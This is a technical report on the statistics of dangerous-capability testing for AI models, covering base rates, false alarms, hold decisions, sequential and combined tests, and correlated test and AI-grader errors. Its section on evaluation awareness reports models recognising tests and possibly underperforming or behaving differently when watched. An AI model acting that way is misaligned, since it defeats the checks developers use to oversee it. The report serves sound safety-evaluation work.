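For a flag to be right half the time, the ratio must be 32 at a base rate of 3%, 49 at 2% and 99 at 1%. Pollanen applied the formula to the tools that US courts use to predict whether defendants will commit violence before trial, and estimated their ratios at about 2 to 6. One of them, COMPAS, had a ratio of 4.3 on data from Florida. Its "high risk" label was right 47% of the time in that dataset, where the base rate was 17.3%, but would be right only 8% of the time at a base rate of 2%.

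The screening test in the worked example has a ratio of 9, which is also well short of 49. Perfect sensitivity would raise the ratio only to 10, because the test would still flag a tenth of harmless models. Pollanen proves that recalibrating a score (rescaling it without changing the order of the cases) cannot help either. Raising the cut-off from 62.8 to about 72 would help, because half of the flagged models would then be dangerous, but the test would miss about 7 of the 20 dangerous models instead of 2.

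Pollanen chose the 50% benchmark because it resembles the legal standard of "more likely than not", and limits the argument to decisions that need high confidence about an individual, such as locking someone up. A company can justify holding back a model at a much lower probability, because doing so deprives nobody of liberty. It can also design a better test and run it on the same model, whereas courts work with fixed records of a person's past.

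### How false alarms accumulate

The 15.5% figure is for one test, but a developer may test each model for several hazards at several checkpoints. If a harmless model takes n tests whose errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − specificityⁿ

At a specificity of 0.90, ten independent tests have a 65% chance of raising at least one false alarm, and thirty have a 96% chance. To keep that chance at 5% over thirty tests, each test would need a specificity of about 0.998. Tests of the same model often share errors, which makes the chance lower than it would be for independent tests. If all thirty tests always returned the same result as each other, the chance would be only 10% at a specificity of 0.90.

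If a developer runs enough tests, at least one positive result is very weak evidence that the model is dangerous. Suppose the developer runs one test for each of ten hazards, and a dangerous model has crossed the threshold for just one of them. The dangerous model tests positive at least once 96% of the time, compared with 65% for a harmless model. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, which raises a 2% base rate only to 2.9%. A report of a positive result should therefore include the number of tests the developer ran.

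Requiring several positives can still produce many false alarms when any combination of tests counts. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator. Matching 15 particular indicators by chance is practically impossible, but there are so many possible sets of 15 that the system would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocents. Similarly, a developer who ran thirty independent tests, each with a specificity of 0.90, and required any three positives would still flag 59% of harmless models.

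### When a positive result justifies a hold

A predictive value of 15.5% may sound too low to act on, but that depends on what the developer stands to lose. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, given all the results so far. Let C be the cost of a needless hold and H the loss that a hold would prevent if the model is dangerous. As with the choice of a cut-off, the developer should hold when the expected loss from going ahead, p × H, exceeds that from holding, (1 − p) × C. This means holding when

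p/(1 − p) > C/H

In words, hold when the odds of danger exceed the cost of a needless hold divided by the loss a hold prevents.

In the worked example, C is always 1 unit, but H grows with access. Suppose first that the developer will test again at every later gate and catch any dangerous model there. A hold after pretraining then prevents only the 1 unit of loss before internal use, so the odds must exceed 1 to 1. H is 10 at the gate before internal use and 100 at the gate before release. The earlier calculation of the best cut-off used 111 units because it assumed a single test with no later tests.

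Later tests will not catch every dangerous model. If each independently misses 10% of them, holding a dangerous model after pretraining prevents an expected loss of 1 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 3 units, and holding it before internal use prevents 20. The last column of the table uses these values.

| Decision | Loss prevented if later tests catch everything | Hold if the probability of danger exceeds | Same, if later tests each miss 10% |
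|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After pretraining | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| Before internal use | 10 | 9% | 5% |
| Before release | 100 | 1% | 1% |

A model flagged by a single screen has a 15.5% chance of being hazardous, which therefore justifies a hold before internal use or release but not after pretraining. The developer can continue post-training while it arranges a confirmatory test, but should not give its staff the model until that test is done.

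The 2% base rate is above the release threshold of about 1%, so the developer should hold even an untested model. The screening test is useful at this stage because a negative result lowers the probability to 0.23%, which is low enough to release the model. If the base rate is 20%, a negative result leaves a probability of 2.7%, so one negative result is not enough for release. With a base rate of 50%, it leaves 10%, which is too high even for internal use. With a base rate of 0.1%, even a positive result raises the probability to only 0.9%, just below the level that would justify holding the model before release.

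The same rule applies to responses milder than a full hold. If tighter security after pretraining causes 0.1 units of loss and prevents the same 1 unit, it is worthwhile when the probability of the hazard is above about 9%, and a positive screen is enough to justify it. Google took similarly limited steps when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its alert threshold, testing more often and bringing safeguards forward, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

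False positives also matter less when a company has already built safeguards. Anthropic says that when it already has the necessary protections, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold. Under the cost rule, this is sensible as long as the protections work and do not hinder many legitimate users.

### Dismissed warnings

A needless hold counts as a loss of one unit in the example, but repeated needless holds can also teach people to ignore the test. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security and turned to studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Security professionals have long known that intruders have the best chance of getting past an electronic alarm during normal working hours, because staff are then more used to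 false alarms and more likely to be lax. About 84% of the screening test's flags are false at a base rate of 2%, so on this evidence its users could easily stop believing it.

Suppose reviewers tired of false alarms dismiss half of all flags without investigating them. Over a thousand generations, this avoids 49 needless holds and a loss of 49 units, but it also lets through 9 of the 18 dangerous models that the test caught, for a loss of 900 units. The test's measured sensitivity is still 0.90, but the combined sensitivity of the test and review is only 0.45.

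Waiting for more evidence is one way to avoid both overreacting to alarms and ignoring them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" for security teams that can't act on every signal. A developer can do the same after pretraining, when few people have access to the model and continuing development carries little risk. Just before release, waiting for more evidence means delaying the release.

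Developers can also tell reviewers in advance how often to expect false alarms. Pollanen recommends that courts print such a warning on risk reports, for example, that a "high violence risk" flag is right about one time in nine. The warning on the screening test's label would be that, at a base rate of 2%, a flag is right about one time in six, and that this is enough to hold a model before internal use or release.

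## How to combine tests in sequence

A developer will often want a second test before it imposes a costly hold on a flagged model. It then needs a rule for turning two results into one decision.

### Two rules for two results

Under the all-positive rule, the developer treats a model as dangerous only if every test is positive. Under the any-positive rule, one positive is enough. Write Se₁ and Sp₁ for the sensitivity and specificity of one test, and Se₂ and Sp₂ for those of the other. If the tests' errors are independent, the two together have these net figures:

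| Rule | Net sensitivity | Net specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All-positive | Se₁ × Se₂ | 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) |
| Any-positive | 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) | Sp₁ × Sp₂ |

Under the all-positive rule, a dangerous model is flagged only if both tests are positive, so the sensitivities multiply if the tests are independent. A harmless model is flagged only if both tests are wrong, so the false-alarm rates multiply too. Under the any-positive rule, the miss rates multiply, as do the rates of correctly clearing harmless models. Independence means that a dangerous model missed by one test is no more likely than any other dangerous model to be missed by the second, and that a harmless model falsely flagged by one test is no more likely than any other harmless model to be falsely flagged by the second.

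The vocabulary varies between fields. Ausvet's online calculator, *Sensitivity and specificity of two tests used in parallel or series*, uses "series" for the all-positive rule and "parallel" for the any-positive rule. Radiopaedia, a reference site for radiologists, uses "serial" and "parallel" for the timing of the tests, and either rule can be used with either timing. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls the all-positive rule "believe the negative" and the any-positive rule "believe the positive". It also describes "believe the extreme", in which only patients whose first result was unclear get the second test. A developer could use this rule by giving the second test only to models that score close to a cut-off.

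With the two tests from the worked example, the all-positive rule has a sensitivity of 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 and a specificity of 1 − 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.998. The any-positive rule has a sensitivity of 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.985 and a specificity of 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882. The table shows the results for 1,000 model generations, 20 of them dangerous. As before, the loss is for a single decision at the end of pretraining and counts 111 units for each miss and 1 for each needless hold.

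| Rule | Missed, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Predictive value | Loss per generation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Screening test only | 2.0 | 98 | 15.5% | 0.32 |
| Confirmatory test only | 3.0 | 20 | 46% | 0.35 |
| All-positive | 4.7 | 2 | 89% | 0.52 |
| Any-positive | 0.3 | 116 | 15% | 0.15 |

The all-positive rule gives the most trustworthy flags but also the highest loss. Compared with screening alone, it avoids 96 needless holds, which reduces the loss by 96 units, but it misses 2.7 more dangerous models, which adds about 300 units. Adding a good test can therefore make a schedule worse if the developer uses the result only to overrule earlier alarms.

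### Why the cheap, sensitive test goes first

If errors are independent, the order of the tests does not affect net sensitivity or specificity, but it does affect how many tests the developer has to run. Under the all-positive rule, a negative first result makes the overall result negative, so the second test is unnecessary. Screening first takes 1,000 screening tests and only 116 confirmatory tests, which saves 884 confirmatory tests, or 88%. Confirming first takes 1,000 confirmatory tests and about 37 screening tests. If a confirmatory test costs 20 times as much as a screening test, screening first costs as much as 3,320 screening tests, while confirming first costs as much as about 20,040.

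Screening first is cheaper here if the confirmatory test costs at least 9% more than the screen. The saving shrinks as models approach the threshold, because the screen flags more of them. It flags 26% of models at a base rate of 20%, and half at a base rate of 50%. The saving is also much smaller under the any-positive rule, where the developer can skip the second test only if the first is positive and so must still run 884 confirmatory tests.

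Sensitivity matters most in the first test because the models it clears don't get a second test. Fanshawe and colleagues point out that a first test with poor sensitivity harms the whole sequence even if the second test is excellent. With the screening test in the example, even a perfect confirmatory test could not raise net sensitivity above 0.90. The screening test's false alarms are easier to correct because the confirmatory test removes 98% of them.

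This is a reason to set a lower cut-off for a screening test when a confirmatory test follows it. If the developer lowers the example's cut-off from 62.8 to 60, 174 models go on to the confirmatory test instead of 116. The two tests in sequence then catch 16.0 of the 20 dangerous models instead of 15.3, and flag 3 harmless models instead of 2.

### When a negative confirmation is not enough

It is tempting to treat the confirmatory test as the final word and release any model it clears. The probabilities do not support this. If the developer ran both tests on all 1,000 generations, the results would look like this:

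| Screening | Confirmatory | Dangerous | Harmless | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | Positive | 15.3 | 2.0 | 89% |
| Positive | Negative | 2.7 | 96.0 | 2.7% |
| Negative | Positive | 1.7 | 17.6 | 8.8% |
| Negative | Negative | 0.3 | 864.4 | 0.03% |

A model that tests positive on the screen and then negative on the confirmatory test has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous, slightly more than an untested model. The positive screen multiplies the odds of danger by 9, but the negative confirmation divides them by only about 6.5, because the confirmatory test misses 15% of dangerous models.

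Under the cost-based rule for holds, a 2.7% chance that the model is dangerous is below the cut-off of about 9% before internal use but above the cut-off of about 1% before release. The developer can let its staff use the model, but should not release it on this evidence. The confirmatory test cannot change the release decision for a flagged model, because the model stays on hold whatever the result. The test is useful before internal use, where negative results lift the hold on 96 harmless models and 2.7 dangerous ones.

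Before internal use, the developer should therefore hold a model only if both tests flag it (the all-positive rule), but before release it should hold a model if either test flags it (the any-positive rule).

A third test could clear the flagged model for release if a negative result divided the odds by at least about 2.8. A negative result on another screening test with independent errors would be more than enough, reducing the probability to 0.3%. A better confirmatory test would also work, but it would need a sensitivity of at least about 0.95. With the current confirmatory test, a negative result is enough for release only if the base rate is below about 0.7%.

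Models that pass the screen have a 0.23% chance of being dangerous, which is already low enough for release. Running the confirmatory test on all 884 of them would catch 1.7 more dangerous models and needlessly hold about 18 harmless ones. If releasing a dangerous model counts as 100 units of loss and a needless hold counts as 1, the extra tests save about 152 units net, or 0.17 units per test. They are worthwhile if each one costs less than about a sixth as much as a needless hold.

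### Wald's sequential test

A developer that can keep testing needs to know when to stop. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave a rule that statisticians still use, the sequential probability ratio test. It grew out of quality control in factories, where inspectors wanted to accept or reject a batch after checking as few items as possible. For a model that may be dangerous, it works as follows:

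1. Choose two target error rates: α, the chance of flagging a harmless model, and β, the chance of clearing a dangerous one. Suppose these are 1% and 5%.
2. Calculate an upper bound, (1 − β)/α = 0.95/0.01 = 95, and a lower bound, β/(1 − α) = 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05.
3. Start with a likelihood ratio of 1. After each test, multiply it by the likelihood ratio of the new result.
4. Flag the model if the running product reaches the upper bound, and clear it if the product falls to the lower bound. Otherwise, test again.

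In the worked example, each positive screen multiplies the ratio by 9 and each negative screen divides it by 9. Two net positives give 81, just short of the 95 needed to flag the model, and three give 729. One net negative gives 0.11, which is still too high to stop testing, and two give 0.012. The developer therefore stops when positives outnumber negatives by three or negatives outnumber positives by two. For example, if a model tests positive, negative, positive, positive and positive, the ratio goes from 9 to 1, 9, 81 and then 729, and the developer flags the model after the fifth test.

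The ratio moves in large steps and overshoots the bounds, so the real error rates are lower than the targets. This procedure flags 0.14% of harmless models and clears 1.2% of dangerous ones. It takes 2.5 screens on average for a harmless model and 3.7 for a dangerous one. A developer that fixed the number of screens in advance would need five, with a majority vote, to meet the same targets.

The method also works inside a single test, with each task as a separate trial. Suppose models just over the danger threshold solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and clearly harmless models solve 30%. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and each failure multiplies it by 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. Nine successes in a row are enough to flag the model, and nine failures in a row to clear it. Mixed results take longer, but the test needs about 35 to 50 tasks on average, compared with about 90 for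 a fixed-length test with the same error rates.

These savings are smallest for borderline models. According to the course notes *Wald’s Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, the method can need more trials than a fixed-length test when the truth lies between the two hypotheses. A model that solves 40% of the hacking tasks would need about as many trials on average as in the fixed-length test, and sometimes many more.

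Wald's procedure has no maximum length, so in practice people add one and accept that some tests will end without an answer. gsDesign's *Binomial SPRT*, a guide to software for designing clinical trials, gives the example of a drug that might raise the rate of serious rashes from 4% to 10%. The trial has 75 treated patients. Seeing no rashes among the first 25 rules out the 10% rate, and seeing five among the first 29 counts as evidence of a raised rate. If the true rate is between 4% and 10%, the trial has a fairly high chance of ending undecided.

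A developer should decide beforehand what to do with a model if its test results are inconclusive. The error targets don't settle this, because Wald's bounds ignore the base rate and how harmful each mistake would be. In the screening example, equal numbers of positives and negatives leave the chance of danger at the 2% base rate, which is too high for release, but one net negative lowers it enough. At a base rate of 50%, two net negatives still leave a 1.2% chance of danger, so release would require a third.

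### Looking at the results before they are all in

Ordinary significance tests assume that the tester fixes the sample size in advance and analyses the data once, after collecting all of it. A tester who checks after every batch and stops at the first significant result is more likely to get a false positive. In 1974 the statistician Klim McPherson published figures for this problem in clinical trials. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) reports that ten looks at accumulating data raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. Ten separate tests on fresh data would raise it to 40%. The increase is smaller for repeated looks because each look reuses the earlier data.

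A team that stops testing as soon as it has significant evidence that a model is dangerous will raise more false alarms. A team under pressure to release will miss more dangerous models if it stops as soon as it has significant evidence of safety. The second habit is more worrying in an AI company, and a standard report of the false-positive rate would not reveal it.

Group-sequential designs correct for repeated looks at the data. The tester plans the number of looks in advance and uses a stricter threshold at each than a single test would need, which keeps the overall error rate at its target. McPherson calculated that with ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each keeps the overall rate at 5%. Stuart Pocock's design also uses the same threshold at every look, about 1.6% for five looks. The O'Brien–Fleming design starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it, from about 0.1% at the second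 of five looks to about 4% at the last. This makes early stopping rare but leaves the final look almost as powerful as an ordinary test. Gordon Lan and David DeMets later showed how to divide the permitted error among looks whose timing can change.

FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline that the US drug regulator published for consultation, covers the practical side. Several of its points carry over to AI testing:

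- Changing the sample size after seeing interim results can more than double the false-positive rate if the analysis ignores the change. Testers who add questions whenever a model's score is borderline run the same risk.
- Trials that stop early tend to overstate the effect, because they stop when the data happen to be extreme. A capability score from a test that stopped early because the model did well is likewise probably too high, and a developer should correct it before using it to set the next model's base rate.
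- Rules for giving up on an unpromising drug should usually be non-binding. If researchers carry on regardless, the false-positive rate does not rise above its target. In the same way, a developer can keep testing a model that already looks harmless without exceeding its target for false alarms.
- Interim looks help less when participants join quickly compared with the time it takes to measure the outcome. In a laboratory study where all the novices start together and finish weeks later, there is little to look at halfway.

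Wald's approach also avoids the problem, because if a model is harmless, the chance that the likelihood ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however many results the tester collects. A developer that flags a model only when the ratio reaches 100 can check after every task and still flag no more than 1% of harmless models. Statisticians call methods with this property "anytime-valid".

### Sequential tests of AI models

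Researchers have started to apply these methods to AI benchmarks, mainly to reduce computation. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, used Pocock's design on records of 206 models that answer questions about images. One of their stopping rules, which suits a gate well, ends testing once testers are confident that the model's score is above or below a set threshold. In a simulated search for good models, they dropped any that scored below 60 points and measured the rest to within 2 points. This took 30% of the full benchmark, compared with 50% without the threshold.

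In their comparisons between pairs of models, the method usually skipped at least 60% of the questions when the two models differed by more than 2 points, but typically needed the whole benchmark when they differed by less than 1.2 points. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, likewise notes that close models may require almost the full set. A developer can therefore expect quick results for models far from the threshold, but little or no saving for those near it.

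*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an AISI tool that stops sampling once the estimate of a model's score is precise enough. In nine trial settings, each with about 200 questions asked ten times, it would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97% and changed the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average. The tool is designed to stop later when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because rare successes may not have appeared yet. None of the nine settings had a success rate that low, and Pilditch tested this safeguard separately.

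For gates, rules based on crossing a threshold work better than rules based on precision, because a gate depends on which side of the cut-off a model is on. Precise scores are still useful for tracking progress between generations. Suppose the cut-off is 50%. An estimate of 49%, give or take 2.5 points, meets the standard of precision set in those trials but doesn't show whether the model is above or below the cut-off. A model that scores about 10% is clearly below it long before its score is known to within 2.5 points. Pilditch also reports that in simulations the tool's 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time when questions varied moderately in difficulty, so a developer should leave some margin.

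Other work from 2026 develops anytime-valid methods. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses earlier models' records to choose which questions to ask a new one, and its error range remains valid whenever the tester stops. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) addresses whether an update has made a model better, worse or neither. An AI judge cheaply compares the two versions' answers, and the method uses its assessments to choose which answers humans should label. This could be useful for frequent small updates, where expert labels are the main expense. *ConSol* (2025) applies Wald's test to a different task, deciding when a model has answered the same question enough times for one answer to be the clear winner.

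Arviv et al. and Pilditch ran their experiments on ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, writing and image recognition. The same statistics would apply to tests for dangerous capabilities, but the savings might differ because agent tasks are fewer, longer and more varied than quiz questions.

### Whether the errors are independent

All the net figures above assume that the tests' errors are independent. Fanshawe and colleagues reviewed how medical statisticians deal with this assumption. Researchers have often studied each test separately, in different groups of patients, so they have no data on how the two tests' errors are correlated. The simplest response is to assume independence, which Fanshawe and colleagues describe as a strong assumption. When data are missing, they recommend recalculating the result for a range of plausible correlations. Where the same patients have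 had both tests, analysts can estimate the correlation directly. More elaborate models can also allow for errors in the final diagnosis, but they need extra assumptions because the data cannot determine so many unknowns.

Fanshawe and colleagues use the example of a stool test for bowel cancer, which has almost the same accuracy as the screening test in the worked example. In a group of 1,309 patients with symptoms, it detected 9 of the 10 cancers and was negative for 90% of the people without cancer. They asked what would happen if everyone took the test twice and doctors acted if either result was positive.

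| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| One test | 0.900 | 0.901 |
| Two tests, assuming independence | 0.990 | 0.811 |
| Two tests, assuming a correlation of 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.856 |
| Two tests, as observed | 0.900 | 0.864 |

The second test also missed the one cancer that the first had missed, so repeating the test caught no more cancers and produced 48 more false alarms. With only ten cancers, the observed sensitivity is very uncertain (95% interval about 0.60 to 0.98), but even the top of that interval is below the 0.990 expected if the two tests missed cancers independently.

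Correlated errors between the two tests are hard to detect when a developer runs the confirmatory test only on models the screen flags, because the developer never learns whether that test would have caught the ones the screen missed. Fanshawe and colleagues note that estimates from this kind of selective testing are generally biased unless the analysis accounts for it. A developer can get better data by running both tests on a sample of models regardless of the first result, and recording how often each combination of results occurs. The sample would include models with deliberately hidden abilities.

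Until it has such data, it should not count repeated negatives as independent evidence. If the second screen always misses the dangerous models that the first one misses, Wald's procedure in the example clears 10% of dangerous models instead of 1.2%.

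## When tests fail together

The formulas for combining two tests need one extra term if the tests tend to miss the same dangerous models, and another if they tend to raise false alarms on the same harmless ones.

### Adding the overlap to the formulas

Let c₊ be the covariance between the two tests' results on dangerous models, and c₋ the covariance on harmless ones. Both are zero if the tests' errors are independent.

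| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both tests flag a dangerous model | Se₁ × Se₂ + c₊ |
| Both tests miss a dangerous model | (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) + c₊ |
| Both tests flag a harmless model | (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) + c₋ |
| Both tests clear a harmless model | Sp₁ × Sp₂ + c₋ |

*Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) credits these formulas to a 1985 paper by Vacek. The tests disagree correspondingly less often, so each test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

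A correlation is easier to interpret than a covariance. If ρ₊ is the correlation on dangerous models, then

c₊ = ρ₊ × √(Se₁(1 − Se₁) × Se₂(1 − Se₂))

and the formula for c₋ is the same with specificities. Suppose that in the worked example the correlation is 0.5 on dangerous models and 0.3 on harmless ones. This makes c₊ about 0.054 and c₋ about 0.013. The losses below are again for a single decision at the end of pretraining.

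| | Independent errors | Correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any-positive sensitivity | 0.985 | 0.931 | 0.900 |
| All-positive sensitivity | 0.765 | 0.819 | 0.850 |
| Any-positive specificity | 0.882 | 0.895 | 0.900 |
| All-positive specificity | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.980 |
| Any-positive loss | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| All-positive loss | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

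Under the any-positive rule, a dangerous model passes only if both tests miss it, so overlapping misses lower sensitivity. Under the all-positive rule, one miss is enough for a dangerous model to pass, so overlapping misses raise sensitivity because fewer dangerous models are missed in total. Overlapping false alarms make it less likely that a harmless model is held under the any-positive rule, but more likely under the all-positive rule, where both tests must flag the model. Under the all-positive rule, the overlap raises that probability from 0.2% to about 1.5%.

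Correlation therefore makes each rule worse at the job people choose it for. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) reached the same conclusion about blood tests for pigs and cattle.

The last column sets the covariance to Dendukuri and Joseph's upper limit, which is the smaller of the two sensitivities minus their product. In the example, this limit corresponds to a correlation of about 0.79 on dangerous models, and the equivalent limit on harmless models is about 0.43. At these limits, the any-positive rule does no better than the screening test alone, and the all-positive rule does no better than the confirmatory test alone.

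With correlations of 0.5 and 0.3, two positive results mean a 53% chance of danger, compared with 89% if the errors were independent. Two negatives leave a 0.16% chance instead of 0.03%, which is still low enough for release. At a base rate of 20%, however, the correlations change the decision. Two negatives would leave a 0.4% chance of danger if the errors were independent, which is low enough for release, but with the correlations they leave 1.9%, which is too high.

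Medical tests can overlap more than this. *Performance Assessment of Coupled Tests* (Chiecchio, Malvano and colleagues, 1994) compared two hormone tests for an underactive thyroid, whose results had a correlation of 0.81 among patients. If the tests had been independent, the any-positive rule would have detected 92% of patients, but it detected 83%. With 81 healthy people for every patient, two positives would have been right 74% of the time under independence, but they were right only 35% of the time. A formula that used the average correlation among healthy people predicted 51%, which was still too high because the correlation was stronger among healthy people with extreme readings, who cause the false alarms. Counting joint false alarms directly is therefore safer than inferring them from how closely two tests' scores usually agree.

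### One cause behind every miss

Reliability engineers deal with the same problem in nuclear power plants, where one flood or one maintenance mistake can disable a pump and all its backups. Their simplest tool, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures comes from causes that disable every component at once, and that the rest are independent. For tests, let q be the probability that such a cause is present when a model is dangerous, and r the miss rate of each test when it is absent. Then

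P(all n tests miss) = q + (1 − q) × rⁿ

Suppose q is 5% and r is 5.3%. Each test then misses 10% of dangerous models, like the screening test in the example.

| Number of tests | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a 5% common cause |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.00% |

The second test brings the miss rate close to 5%, and no number of further tests can bring it below that. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes a similar comparison for ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, and in 10% of cases if they are perfectly correlated.

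A 5% floor also means that negative results can divide the odds of danger by at most 20, however many the developer collects. At a base rate of 20%, this leaves at least a 1.2% chance that the model is dangerous, so no number of negative results from those tests would justify release under the cost rule.

Some overlap has a more benign explanation. Dendukuri and Joseph point out that severe parasitic infections are easier to detect under a microscope, so if another test also works better on severe cases, both tests will tend to miss the mild ones. AI models just above a danger threshold are like mild cases. Suppose each test catches only half of the dangerous models closest to the threshold, which make up a fifth of the total, and catches all the others. Each test still has a sensitivity of 0.90, but two tests both miss 5% of dangerous models, instead of the 1% expected if their misses were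 independent. Here a third test does help, cutting the joint miss rate to 2.5%. The models that all three tests miss are also among the least dangerous of the dangerous models.

A yes-or-no factor, one that is either present or absent, is worse. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016), a statistical paper on imperfect medical tests, finds that the covariance between two tests is largest when such a factor strongly affects both. Several likely causes of failure in AI testing are yes-or-no factors.

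### What tests of the same model share

The same team often runs every test, and it will probably use similar prompts, software and limits on computation throughout. A token budget that is too small for one long cybersecurity task is likely to be too small for the others, which would make all the scores too low.

Tests may also share questions or the assumptions behind them. If two biology tests draw on the same published protocols, both may leave out practical skills that laboratory workers learn from each other. If the answers to both have leaked into the model's training data, both may raise false alarms. Renaming the tests or having different people rewrite the same questions does little to fix either problem.

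The hardest cause to deal with is a capability that nobody thought to test. Every test in the suite misses it, however carefully the developer runs them. A developer can use experiments to set the common-cause share for a known weakness, but for an unforeseen capability it can only use judgement and allow some probability that the whole suite has missed something.

### AI graders that make the same mistakes

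Developers often use language models to mark written answers, because experts take too long to mark thousands of them. A grader that wrongly rejects good answers lowers the score on every test that uses it. Using several graders from different companies doesn't fully solve this, because they tend to be wrong about the same answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, each may therefore become a better grader, but adding a second grader may help less.

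Kim and colleagues also used models as graders, with each grader's own answers in place of the answer key. The graders scored models weaker than themselves too high, because those models shared some of the graders' mistakes. They scored stronger models too low, because a grader marks a correct answer wrong if its own answer to that question is wrong. When a developer tests its most capable model yet and all the graders are older models, they may all underestimate the new one.

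Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of graders adds. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation:

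effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel of nine judges was right 72% of the time, no better than its best member. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, and more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, and when they were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the effective number of independent judges above about 2.6.

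Kohli chose many sentences that people disagree about, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. But differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall, and the pattern also appeared when the task was to choose the better of two answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) extends the finding to graders built specially for making decisions. General language models repeated nearly all of one such model's confident errors, and running the two kinds in sequence brought only small gains.

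These experiments did not involve dangerous-capability tests. Many cybersecurity tasks need no AI grader, since a program can check whether the model obtained a hidden piece of text. The problem is greater for open-ended answers in biology. There, a developer should have experts mark a sample of answers and check whether its AI graders get the same ones wrong.

### Models that recognise tests

A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use, may behave differently in the test. If it recognises every test and holds back each time, all the tests will miss the capability. The opposite error is also possible, because a model may behave badly in a simulation when it judges that its actions have no real consequences.

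Several measurements from 2025 suggested that models can often recognise tests. *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it's in alignment evaluations*, from the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that the model mentioned being evaluated in up to 33% of runs of one test. The model may have recognised the test more often than that, since it can do so without mentioning it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records into tests and real use. It scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies scored higher than its predecessors. The models also recognised most of the individual benchmarks easily, so replacing one standard benchmark with another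 is unlikely to remove the problem.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on how often a model would recognise a test without prompting, provided that the models answered honestly. The scores do not show what a model would do after recognising a test. The real-use records came from public sources, which may differ from any company's traffic. Writing style also affected the results. About 11% of the variation in how test-like the real-use records seemed was explained by which model had written them. A score of 0.89 is therefore evidence that a common cause could exist, but it gives no estimate of q.

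Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests of extreme behaviour such as blackmail, according to a system card passage quoted by Willison (2025). The model often remarked that it was in a test, and the suite consisted of many similar variants of only three scenarios. Anthropic expected the model to recognise the variants even when it did not say so, so the large number of runs gave little protection against the tests failing together.

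A model's ability to recognise tests is a more obvious problem for behaviour tests, which measure what a model chooses to do, than for capability tests, which measure what it can do. Knowing that it is being tested does not give a model the skill to solve a hard problem. But a model that can recognise a capability test can also underperform on it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that behaviour tests matter more as models gain dangerous capabilities, because the risk then depends more on whether they would use them.

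### Why retesting checkpoints adds so little

Suppose a developer runs the same suite on ten successive checkpoints and every result is negative. These results provide less evidence than ten independent tests would, because the questions, software, graders and testing team are the same each time, and each checkpoint inherits most of its behaviour from the one before. With the 5% common cause above, a model that was dangerous throughout would still have a 5% chance of passing all ten tests, compared with 1 in 10 billion if the errors were independent.

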